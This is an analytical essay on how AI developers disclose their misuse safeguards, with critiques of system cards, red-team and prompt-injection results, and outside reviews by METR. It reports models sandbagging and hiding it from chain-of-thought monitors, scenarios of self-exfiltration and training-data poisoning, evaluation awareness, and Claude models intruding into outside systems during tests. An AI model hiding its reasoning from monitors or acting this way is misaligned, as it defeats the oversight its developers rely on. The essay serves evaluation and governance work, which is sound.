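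Clymer and colleagues' safety case is a good source of such findings, because it divides one large claim into smaller ones that can each fail. The verdict depends, for example, on these claims:

- The test requests represent what attackers would ask for.
- The testers are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use.
- The model behaves in tests as it does after release.
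- The developer keeps the safeguards in place for as long as the model is available.

A system card has no room for the whole argument about safeguards, but the developer could name the two or three claims it is least sure of and state what evidence would refute each. Outsiders can notice when the condition is met if the developer writes "we would restrict access if a universal jailbreak went unfixed for a week" rather than "we would revisit this decision if new information emerged," which is too vague to commit it to anything.

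### What carries over from STREAM

Researchers have already written detailed rules for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They revised the criteria after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. For each criterion, a reviewer awards one point, half a point or nothing, based only on information in the model report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later applied the criteria to three reports that predate them.

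Each of STREAM's six groups of criteria has a counterpart for safeguards:

| Group | What STREAM requires for a capability test | Counterpart for a safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Type of attacker, route to harm, capability of concern, a sample question | Attacker to stop, blocked and allowed content, a sample request |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions, origin of the answer key, agreement between graders | Size and origin of the harmful and harmless sets, and who decided which was which |
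| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, efforts to bypass them | The same, with the success rate of those efforts |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, margins of error, results under other conditions | Recall, false-positive rate, the worst bypass, results with individual layers switched off |
| Baseline | Human performance or another comparison | The unprotected model, or the previous safeguards |
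| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would falsify them, predictions, time for review before release, notable disagreements | The same, applied to residual risk |

The elicitation criteria come closest to covering safeguards, but they are designed for capability tests, where refusals get in the way because the tester wants to know what the model could do without its restrictions. A safeguard test measures whether the model refuses. McCaslin and colleagues' model answer for an elicitation criterion describes 47 jailbreaking techniques, along with other methods of getting past the safeguards, that a team developed over six weeks and 240 hours of work. It documents the effort well but doesn't include how often the techniques worked, which a reader needs to know to judge the safeguards.

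A developer could therefore satisfy STREAM with tests of an unprotected model and disclose almost nothing about residual risk. STREAM recommends that developers ideally test versions with and without safeguards, but the results still need careful interpretation. It cites an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that produced the unrestricted version had also made it less capable.

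STREAM's criteria do not cover exemptions, false positives, response times, trusted access or changes since the previous release. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the criteria are not sufficient for red-teaming and measure only the quality of reporting. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it in enough detail for readers to recognise its flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's principles fill part of the gap because they concern safeguards directly, and the Institute has turned them into a template of concrete questions for developers.

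### What audit cards add about the testers

The value of a red-team result depends on who did the testing and under what conditions. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a format for recording this context, either in a separate document or as a section of a system card. It has six parts:

- who the assessors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated and why
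- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how the developer or other client selected and paid them
- who reviewed the work and how readers can request corrections

Throughout, assessors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations, along with any changes that would make the results obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model.

What a safeguard test shows depends on how much access the testers had. If testers know how the classifiers work and can make unlimited attempts but still fail, that is fairly strong evidence that the safeguards work, whereas failure by testers with a standard account and two days is much weaker evidence. But a success is worse news when the testers had little access, because ordinary attackers could repeat it.

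Staufer and colleagues found that this information is often missing. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 1.25 for what the assessors evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only seven reports gave even minimal information on access, and none gave comprehensive information. These scores measure disclosure, so a low one doesn't show that an evaluation was poor or its assessors biased, but it leaves readers unable to rule out either.

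### What transfers from proposals for internal models

Developers also use their most capable models for their own research and engineering. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes disclosures about this use in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For mitigations, developers would report which ones are in place, how they have stress-tested them, and how their models score on tests of misalignment and of how easy the models are to monitor. In a stress test, a developer might prompt a model or train it further to see whether it can consistently fool its monitors.

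They recognise that companies may not answer every question at once, so they put four disclosures first:

1. which concerning model behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
2. how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
3. which safety mitigations are in place
4. what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what methods

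Monitoring plans and the list of mitigations apply easily to public products, if the developer also reports on user behaviour. The comparison of capabilities would be between the general release and the version for trusted users. Human review of training changes applies least well, because it is meant to catch errors or sabotage in AI-written work before they affect later models. A public card could still include a similar figure, such as the share of flagged conversations that people read.

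The first four questions don't include the one about stress tests. Charnock and colleagues chose disclosures that offer significant benefits with little burden or risk for companies, and several overlap with what developers already publish or must report to regulators. That is a sensible way to get companies started, but for public deployment, stress tests should come near the top, because a list of safeguards without test results gives a reader almost no basis for estimating an attacker's chance of getting through.

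### Do long checklists make better cards?

A checklist can make a document longer without adding information. A developer can answer every question with a careful but uninformative paragraph, and readers may then struggle to find the two figures that matter. This is hard to avoid, as the grading scale in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* shows. Its grades rise as the description goes from a few sentences to a dedicated section, and it explicitly ignores the substance and effectiveness of what the developer reports, so a longer description could improve the grade without adding evidence.

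Several of the proposals acknowledge related dangers. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers will treat a standard as a maximum rather than a minimum. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* discusses "safetywashing", in which a company appears safer by publishing metrics that do little for safety, and concludes that disclosure should focus on substantive safety outcomes.

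McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers. They dropped items whose value to outside reviewers was unclear and replaced vague prompts with specific ones. For example, a reviewer can ask what experience the question-writers had and whether someone independent checked the answers, instead of asking how the developer created the test. Many of the team's own sample answers took only a few sentences. Five people also scored two real reports with a draft of the standard, and the team clarified the wording where needed.

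Specific questions help, but readers also need to know which answers matter most. STREAM partly addresses this too. A developer that declares a test unimportant to its safety assessment can get full marks on one criterion without explaining which scores would be worrying. Developers could apply the same idea more widely when reporting on safeguards. If a model is too weak to help with an attack, one sentence on each item may be enough. If the release depends on the safeguards, the card should open with the verdict, the largest gap in coverage and the most serious bypass that testers found, and leave details of test construction to an appendix. "Not measured" should be an acceptable answer, since it is shorter and more useful than a paragraph that obscures the lack of a measurement.

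### A vague passage and an assessable one

Here is an invented passage about biological misuse, in a style that leaves readers with little to assess:

> We take biological risks seriously. Multiple layers of industry-leading safeguards protect the model, and our classifiers block more than 90% of harmful requests. Experts red-teamed the model extensively before release. We continue to monitor for misuse, and we consider the remaining risk acceptable.

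The same developer could have written:

> The safeguards should stop people without laboratory training from getting help to produce a dangerous pathogen. We block step-by-step protocols for such agents and allow textbook biology. An input classifier and an output classifier cover our app and API. On one partner's platform, which carries 4% of traffic, only the input classifier runs. Thirty vetted laboratories use the model without either classifier, and we log all their use. Together, the classifiers caught 564 of 600 harmful requests from outside biologists (94%, with a 95% interval of 92% to 96%) and flagged 0.2% of 50,000 harmless biology conversations. The previous safeguards caught 96% of the same requests. Ten paid outside testers spent 800 hours on the release version and found one universal jailbreak. We closed it in three days, and they could not get it working again in another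 100 hours. Staff reviewed half of flagged accounts within three hours and 95% within two days. Before testing, we decided to release the model only if no known universal jailbreak remained open. We judge the residual risk from untrained people to be low, but we make no such claim about trained biologists. We would restrict access if a new universal jailbreak stayed open for more than a week.

The second version is several times as long and less flattering, but it gives readers enough detail to argue with. It shows that recall has fallen since the previous safeguards and that the 94% figure does not apply to the partner's platform, for which the developer gives no result. A critic could also object that the release rule is too lenient, since it would allow a release after very little testing as long as nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

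## What do developers publish about their safeguards today?

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model whose safety depends heavily on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This roughly means it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance. In one test, Astra built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours, using the browser's source code and standard research tools, with almost no human help. Experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours.

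A developer that releases such a model has to show that the safeguards keep most of this ability away from attackers. The table compares OpenAI's card with the nine items from the previous section. In the table, the misuse monitor checks for people seeking harmful help, and the misalignment monitor checks for harmful actions the model takes that the user didn't ask for. "Not stated" means that the information is not in the card's section on safeguards.

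| Item | What OpenAI reports | Gaps and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and blocking line | Three catastrophic cyber scenarios; novices seeking known pathogens; examples of restricted work | Details of three biological scenarios withheld as hazardous |
| Safeguards in place | Refusal training, classifiers, two monitoring systems, account enforcement, trusted access | Which "higher risk" uses get an extra classifier: not stated |
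| Coverage and exemptions | Misuse monitor on all conversations; one interface exempt from the misalignment monitor | Shares of traffic: not stated |
| Recall and false-positive rate | Combined results for both tiers of the misuse monitor; refusal results for the model alone | Monitor tested on hard cases, which differ from ordinary traffic |
| Red-teaming | Four outside firms; large automated searches | Names of the four firms, testers' hours and pay: not stated |
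| Detection and response | List of possible sanctions | Response times and thresholds: not stated |
| Trusted access | Cyber tasks completed with and without the standard restrictions | Number of vetted users: not stated |
| Changes since the last card | Results for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beside Astra's on most tests | Several tests are new or revised |
| Decision rule and verdict | Safeguards "sufficient" for public launch | Rule, level of residual risk and grounds for reversal: not stated |

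The card's great length is a poor guide to how much it contains about safeguards. Of the 56 figures and 22 tables in its main body, the safeguards section has four tables and no figures, while the section on whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning has 20 figures. Much of the rest of the card covers capabilities and everyday behaviour. A short passage on safeguards can also depend on a long description in another document. For two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI mostly refers readers to the safeguards in its older GPT-5.6 card.

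### Whom the safeguards should stop

For cyber misuse, OpenAI names three outcomes it wants to prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It considers both small groups and well-resourced ones. It also looks at whole campaigns, because a user can divide an attack into steps that each look acceptable and spread them across several sessions, accounts and products.

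In biology threat models, the main attacker is a novice who wants to produce a known pathogen. OpenAI worked through three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, but shared them only with selected outside reviewers. It discloses more about which requests it blocks for ordinary users, such as help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment or linking several software flaws into one attack.

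OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argued similarly for both biology and cyber that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. If this is right, an attacker has to get past the safeguards many times, so even an imperfect safeguard is fairly strong.

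The argument seems weaker for cyber, because Astra can now carry out most of the steps of an attack itself. In the browser test, people supplied little more than an initial prompt stating the goal. An attacker might therefore need only one successful request, while a novice with a pathogen needs hundreds. The monitors can still inspect each step Astra takes, but to catch an attack they must now identify the model's own work as part of one.

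### What the model refuses, with and without other safeguards

OpenAI ran most of its refusal tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and monitors used in deployment. Only the last two rows of the table come from a version with safeguards switched on. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran those two tests.

| Test | Result reported | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
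|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests | Safety score, 0 to 1 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Harmless biology requests | Score for avoiding needless refusals, 0 to 1 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Jailbreaks, severe biology | Refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Jailbreaks, cyber | Refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Cyber chats based on real use | Safety score, 0 to 1 | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| SecureBio's harmful requests | Refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
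| SecureBio's harmless requests | Allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the jailbreak prompts, but the comparison favours Astra. Attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. To check that Astra had learned more than the tricks in its training data, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

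Even so, the model resisted cyber jailbreaks least well of the five categories. About 8.5% of these attempts got harmful help from it (95% interval roughly 6% to 12%). Astra is most dangerous in this field, so the residual risk depends heavily on how many of these attempts the monitors would have stopped, which the test could not measure because it did not include them.

Astra also scored slightly lower than its predecessor on cyber chats based on real use, falling 0.030 short of a perfect score compared with 0.017. It did better in one of two kinds of simulated agent work and worse in the other. The table for these tests has no margins of error, so the differences may be noise, but the accompanying summary does not mention them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven points about the launch, including that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

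The overview also describes a "Pareto improvement", meaning that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. That claim comes from tests across a broad range of topics, but in biology, needless refusals became more common. The shortfall on OpenAI's own test doubled, from 0.011 to 0.022, and the share of harmless requests that failed SecureBio's test rose from 1% to 4.7%.

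### Why two biology tests disagree

OpenAI's test suggests that Astra almost never gives an unsafe answer to a severe biology request. In SecureBio's test, Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests it should have refused. SecureBio tested the better protected version, so extra safeguards can't explain why its result was worse.

The most likely explanation is that the two organisations used different requests and different standards for what the system should refuse. SecureBio decided which requests the system should refuse, and it may have included some that OpenAI's policy allows. Its test counts a vague reply with no substance as a refusal, so the 17.1% are replies that answered the question to some extent. These replies may not all be dangerous. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that such replies varied considerably in risk.

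If most of the replies in the 17.1% are harmless textbook answers, OpenAI merely allows more than SecureBio would, but if many contain steps towards a weapon, the safeguards have a serious gap. A breakdown of those replies by severity would help readers tell which is true without revealing the replies.

### A safeguard that helped one model more than another

The card contains one clean comparison of results with and without a safeguard. OpenAI gave its models office tasks in simulated email, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. It then repeated the tests with a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user for approval.

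| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, harmful outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Astra, harmful outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved harmful outcomes for the older model but made little difference to Astra, which already caused few without it. Astra's data-leak rate was marginally higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). A developer therefore can't assume a safeguard will be as useful on a new model as it was on the last one.

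This comparison covers accidents during legitimate work. An equivalent table for misuse would show how many jailbreaks succeed against the model alone, with classifiers on, and with both classifiers and account bans.

### Which conversations the monitors cover

The misuse monitor applies to all conversations and has two tiers. First, fast classifiers flag conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model trained to reason about safety then classifies the kind of risk the response poses and blocks it if the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the internal activations of the model writing the answer, which are the numbers computed inside its network. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

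The second tier checks only what the first tier passes on, so it cannot catch what the first tier misses. OpenAI therefore helps readers by reporting how well the two tiers perform together. It built the test from borderline or risky conversations in real traffic, cases from its own investigators and synthetic examples, and had specialists check all of this material. A test this difficult is useful for finding weaknesses, but not for calculating what share of flags in everyday use are correct.

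OpenAI also trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. This is sensible, and a figure for how often the classifiers catch requests that the model wrongly answers would show whether it works.

False alarms can disrupt customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse or unauthorised behaviour. This can slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. Interrupting a long-running agent may waste hours of work, so the harm from false alarms depends on when they happen as well as how often.

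The misalignment monitor has narrower coverage. OpenAI's overview promises it for "all tool-using inference", meaning whenever outside users have Astra take actions with software tools. The full card lists two qualifications:

- The monitor does not run on Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time.
- On another interface, the Responses API, some requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor checks them one by one and can send an alert, but it can't connect them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

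The first exemption may matter little. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, so the model may not be able to use tools through that interface. But readers have to combine passages from two distant parts of the card to work this out. The second qualification is more worrying, because the threat model explicitly includes attacks whose steps look harmless on their own.

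The monitor also runs alongside the model without approving each action in advance, and OpenAI accepts that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Deleting a customer's database takes seconds, so for such actions the monitor's delay matters as much as its recall. The card contains no figure for the delay.

### What the misalignment monitor can miss

OpenAI is most candid about the limits of this monitor. Before acting, Astra reasons in text, called a chain of thought, and the monitor reads this text along with the model's actions. Monitoring works less well if a model can leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. In a test of whether models can follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

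OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use this control to evade detection. In one set of tests, OpenAI told the model to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, which researchers call sandbagging, and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning and checked specifically for sandbagging caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of the monitor that OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none from either model. On a set of programming tasks, it caught 2.1% when Astra had instructions to hide.

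Other kinds of misbehaviour were much easier to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, a monitor that could see its actions and reasoning detected every successful attack. A deliberately wrong answer is harder to detect because it looks just like an honest mistake, while an attack leaves visible traces. Recall varied from almost 0% to 100% depending on the type of misbehaviour, which a single figure for "misalignment" would not show.

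OpenAI told Astra to misbehave in these tests, so the results measure what the model can do but not how often it would do so unprompted. The company's case for release relies mainly on separate behavioural tests, in which Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor, with monitoring as an additional layer. The sandbagging result casts some doubt on those tests, because a model that can hide a deliberate failure might also be able to hide bad intentions during a test.

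OpenAI recognises this problem and concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Few companies would choose to publicise such a finding, but doing so lets outsiders use OpenAI's own evidence to challenge the release decision.

### What the red teams found

OpenAI tested the combined safeguards against misuse in two main ways. First, it had automated attackers search for jailbreaks, with privileged access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The searches found new ways to get help developing cyberattacks. OpenAI put countermeasures in place and continues to test them, but the card does not give the number of jailbreaks or the time the fixes took.

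The company estimates that one part of this work used computing time equal to 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. That includes only the computing Astra did while under attack, not the attackers' own. The figure shows a serious effort, but it can't be converted into the chance that an attack gets through, because the same number of hours could have gone into testing thousands of different ideas or many variations on a few.

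Second, four private firms tried to break the safeguards. They used a special interface that showed which stage had blocked each attempt, so they could look for weak points more systematically than a customer could. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreaks that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then used ExploitBench to measure how much of its skill the model kept. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome.

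"No jailbreaks that met these criteria" is a narrower result than "no successful attacks". An attack that worked on only one task, or that produced poor-quality help, may not have qualified. Focusing on attacks that work broadly and leave the model's skill intact makes sense when judging catastrophic risk. A count of the lesser successes would still help readers, since attackers often combine several partly successful techniques.

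OpenAI believes that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Clymer and colleagues try to measure that time and effort in their safety case. To check whether the jailbreaks are this hard to find, a reader would need to know how many hours the testers spent, which the card does not include.

### Zero successes in 16,600 emails

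Some of the most precise figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI reports that in its own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate test with a curated set of 1,810 such attacks. It estimated that an attacker had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

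The two results are closer than they look. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's figure is still higher, perhaps because its attacks were harder, but both results show that a persistent attacker will sometimes succeed. Reporting the chance of success over several attempts makes this much clearer.

In late September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a user's email and other recurring work. In one test, OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. In another, an automated attacker kept improving a single email in response to the agent's behaviour. It made 2,638 attempts in 100 separate chains, and none succeeded.

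By the rule from earlier, zero successes in 2,638 independent attempts would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.11%. But attempts within a chain were revisions of the same email. Treating only the 100 chains as independent gives an upper bound of about 3% per chain. The same correction applies to the 16,600 emails, which OpenAI delivered in 100 batches. OpenAI reports how the tests were organised as well as their total size, which is good practice because it lets readers make this correction.

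### How much trusted access unlocks

Security professionals who pass OpenAI's checks can use a less restricted setting called Daybreak Blue. The card shows how many tasks Astra completes in each setting.

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These figures are among the most useful in the card because they show how much an attacker would gain by stealing a vetted account, and that the standard restrictions hold back most of Astra's ability on plainly worded requests. Daybreak Blue still has limits. Under it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

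OpenAI's threat model includes stolen accounts, and individual members must turn on extra account security before they can use the setting. Before the launch, OpenAI said advanced cyber work would begin with a group of testers, followed by Daybreak Blue. The number of vetted users matters because each one is another account to protect. OpenAI has a separate biology programme for vetted organisations, but the card has no similar comparison of what that programme unlocks.

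Anthropic similarly offers two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it describes as configurations of one model with identical weights. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners that defend critical software, while Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on benchmarks except where its classifiers trigger, in which case it scores about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

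If the classifiers work, someone who asks Fable 5 for restricted help gets roughly the performance of Opus 4.8. However, benchmark questions aren't written to evade the classifiers, and an attacker who disguised a request well enough would get the performance of Mythos 5. The benchmark results therefore show the safeguards' effect when they trigger, but not how often they fail to trigger.

### "Sufficient", "low" and "very low"

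OpenAI's leadership judged Astra's safeguards "sufficient" for public launch, on the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. Both relied on a longer internal report, which the published section summarizes without the details that might help attackers. Readers can't tell from the word "sufficient" whether OpenAI considers the remaining risk tiny, or substantial but worth taking.

OpenAI's promise about monitoring has a similar gap. The company writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that its models behave well, but it does not state the limit. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a future model had crossed it. OpenAI plans to publish more about its approach.

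Anthropic states a level of risk in its system cards. In the card for Opus 4.8, it concluded that catastrophic risks from deployment "remain low given our current mitigations". It also argued that the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. That comparison offers limited reassurance about misuse, because only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, and a model with the same abilities poses more risk when anyone can open an account. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends mainly on the mitigations.

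Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares the model with Fable 5, which was already in general use. It describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall and reports no new concerning signs in Opus 5's behavior. Anthropic had judged Fable 5's "alignment risk", the danger from the model's own unwanted actions, to be very low. The comparison holds for misuse by people only if the safeguards on the two models are equally strong.

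Safeguards can change even when capabilities stay the same. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, reports that Opus 5's cyber safeguards now let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, because developers need to find bugs in their own work. The safeguards still block the same search in compiled programs, where it is more useful to attackers. NeuralTrust also says that a probe screens the model's internal activations across all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second classifier.

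A vendor's blog is weaker evidence than a system card, but the change it describes shows what a capability comparison leaves out. Much of the world's most important software has public source code, which attackers can read. Whether the new line adds much risk depends on how often attackers could already find such flaws with other tools and how much faster defenders can now repair them.

Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Its Transparency Hub has short summaries of each model's capabilities, safety tests and deployment safeguards, which are quicker to read than the full system cards. Anyone who wants to dispute a verdict of "low" risk still needs the test conditions, exemptions and failures behind it.

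## What have outside reviewers been able to check?

A reader of a system card can question the developer's reasoning but has to take most of the card's facts on trust. Some outside reviewers can check more because a few developers have shown them unpublished evidence or let them test the safeguards. Their access largely determines what they can establish.

| Access | What a reviewer can establish | What the reviewer still takes on trust |
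|---|---|---|
| Published text | Whether the argument holds together and the figures agree | That the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Text plus non-public evidence | Whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether redactions matter | That the developer handed over everything relevant |
| The system itself | Whether the safeguards withstand the attacks the testers try | That other users and products get the same protection |

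### What readers can find in the text alone

Any reader can find errors and contradictions in a published document, but only if it is specific enough. Examples include NVIDIA's impossible risk score of 49 and OpenAI's promise to monitor all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, which the full system card qualifies.

Longer documents give readers more to dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. In his newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also found it odd that the core threat models leave out cyberattacks. A careful reader can make both criticisms without access to the company's data, because they concern the report's argument.

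Errors in the underlying facts are much harder to find this way. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that, since the previous report, the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" and Anthropic had revised its view of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Outsiders learned of that gap from Anthropic's disclosure. They could not have found it by reading earlier documents closely, because Anthropic had not noticed it yet.

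More public detail might have helped indirectly, though. A company has to check which classifiers cover which access routes before it can publish a list, and whoever compiled the list might have found the gap.

Preparing evidence for outsiders did expose a mistake in another case. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations that were mistakenly connected to the internet. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company identified the set in August while assembling records that METR had requested, before METR had analysed anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review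 the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

### METR's pilot review of 2025

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that draw on non-public evidence as well as the public text. The reviews cover misalignment and the automation of research. They do not assess whether Anthropic's classifiers stop people from misusing Claude, but they show what a reviewer gains from access to such evidence.

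| METR's review | Subject | What METR saw beyond the public report | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers, interviews | Low |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Additional non-public materials | Very low, but the report did not show it |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Internal version of the report only | Low, with doubts about the method |
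| 5 November 2026 | Automated research by models as of 15 July | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Low, but a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

The 2025 review was a pilot. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control. They based their conclusion on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations.

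According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming assumptions on which METR's verdict would depend. It then asked follow-up questions, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's responses, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of them.

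METR also compared the public report with the unredacted one and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction. Most of the redactions made no difference to METR's assessment. The exceptions were details that helped to rule out a dramatic jump in capability between models, including an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. METR agreed that these details should stay private but recommended that Anthropic summarise them, and the final report says that METR had received the estimate.

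The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on bad motives "instinctually", without writing out the thoughts that Anthropic's evaluations looked for. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but the possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic dealt with many of METR's other objections before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

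An attentive reader could have raised several of these objections from the public report alone. For instance, Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, and METR replied that being easy to trick is very weak evidence about competence. But METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1, so an ordinary reader could not have checked that judgment.

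### A conclusion that the report did not support

METR's next review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR also drew on its own measurements of the model and early results from unreleased tests, so it was not limited to evidence Anthropic had chosen. The main disagreement in METR (2026) was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

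The May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in a report that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of the problem was an internal survey on the use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

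One response can matter in a small survey. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 employees are asked whether a model could replace a researcher, and all 20 are recorded as saying no. If they are a random sample, the upper bound at 95% confidence on the share who would say yes is about 14%. If one of the "no" answers was really a blank, and that person would have said yes, the bound rises to about 22%. A reviewer therefore needs the individual responses as well as the summary. Even a perfect count would measure only what employees believe, which may differ from what the model can do.

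METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which focused on full automation of research. AI could speed up research substantially, and to a dangerous degree, well before that point. A reader could have raised this objection from the public text.

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was incapable of such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. A developer can therefore be right about residual risk even when the evidence it publishes is too weak to support its conclusion.

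METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published two reviews, one of the report it received and one that took the expected changes into account. An appendix sets out the differences. Even if Anthropic corrects the report, readers can still see what was wrong with the original and what the review achieved.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report
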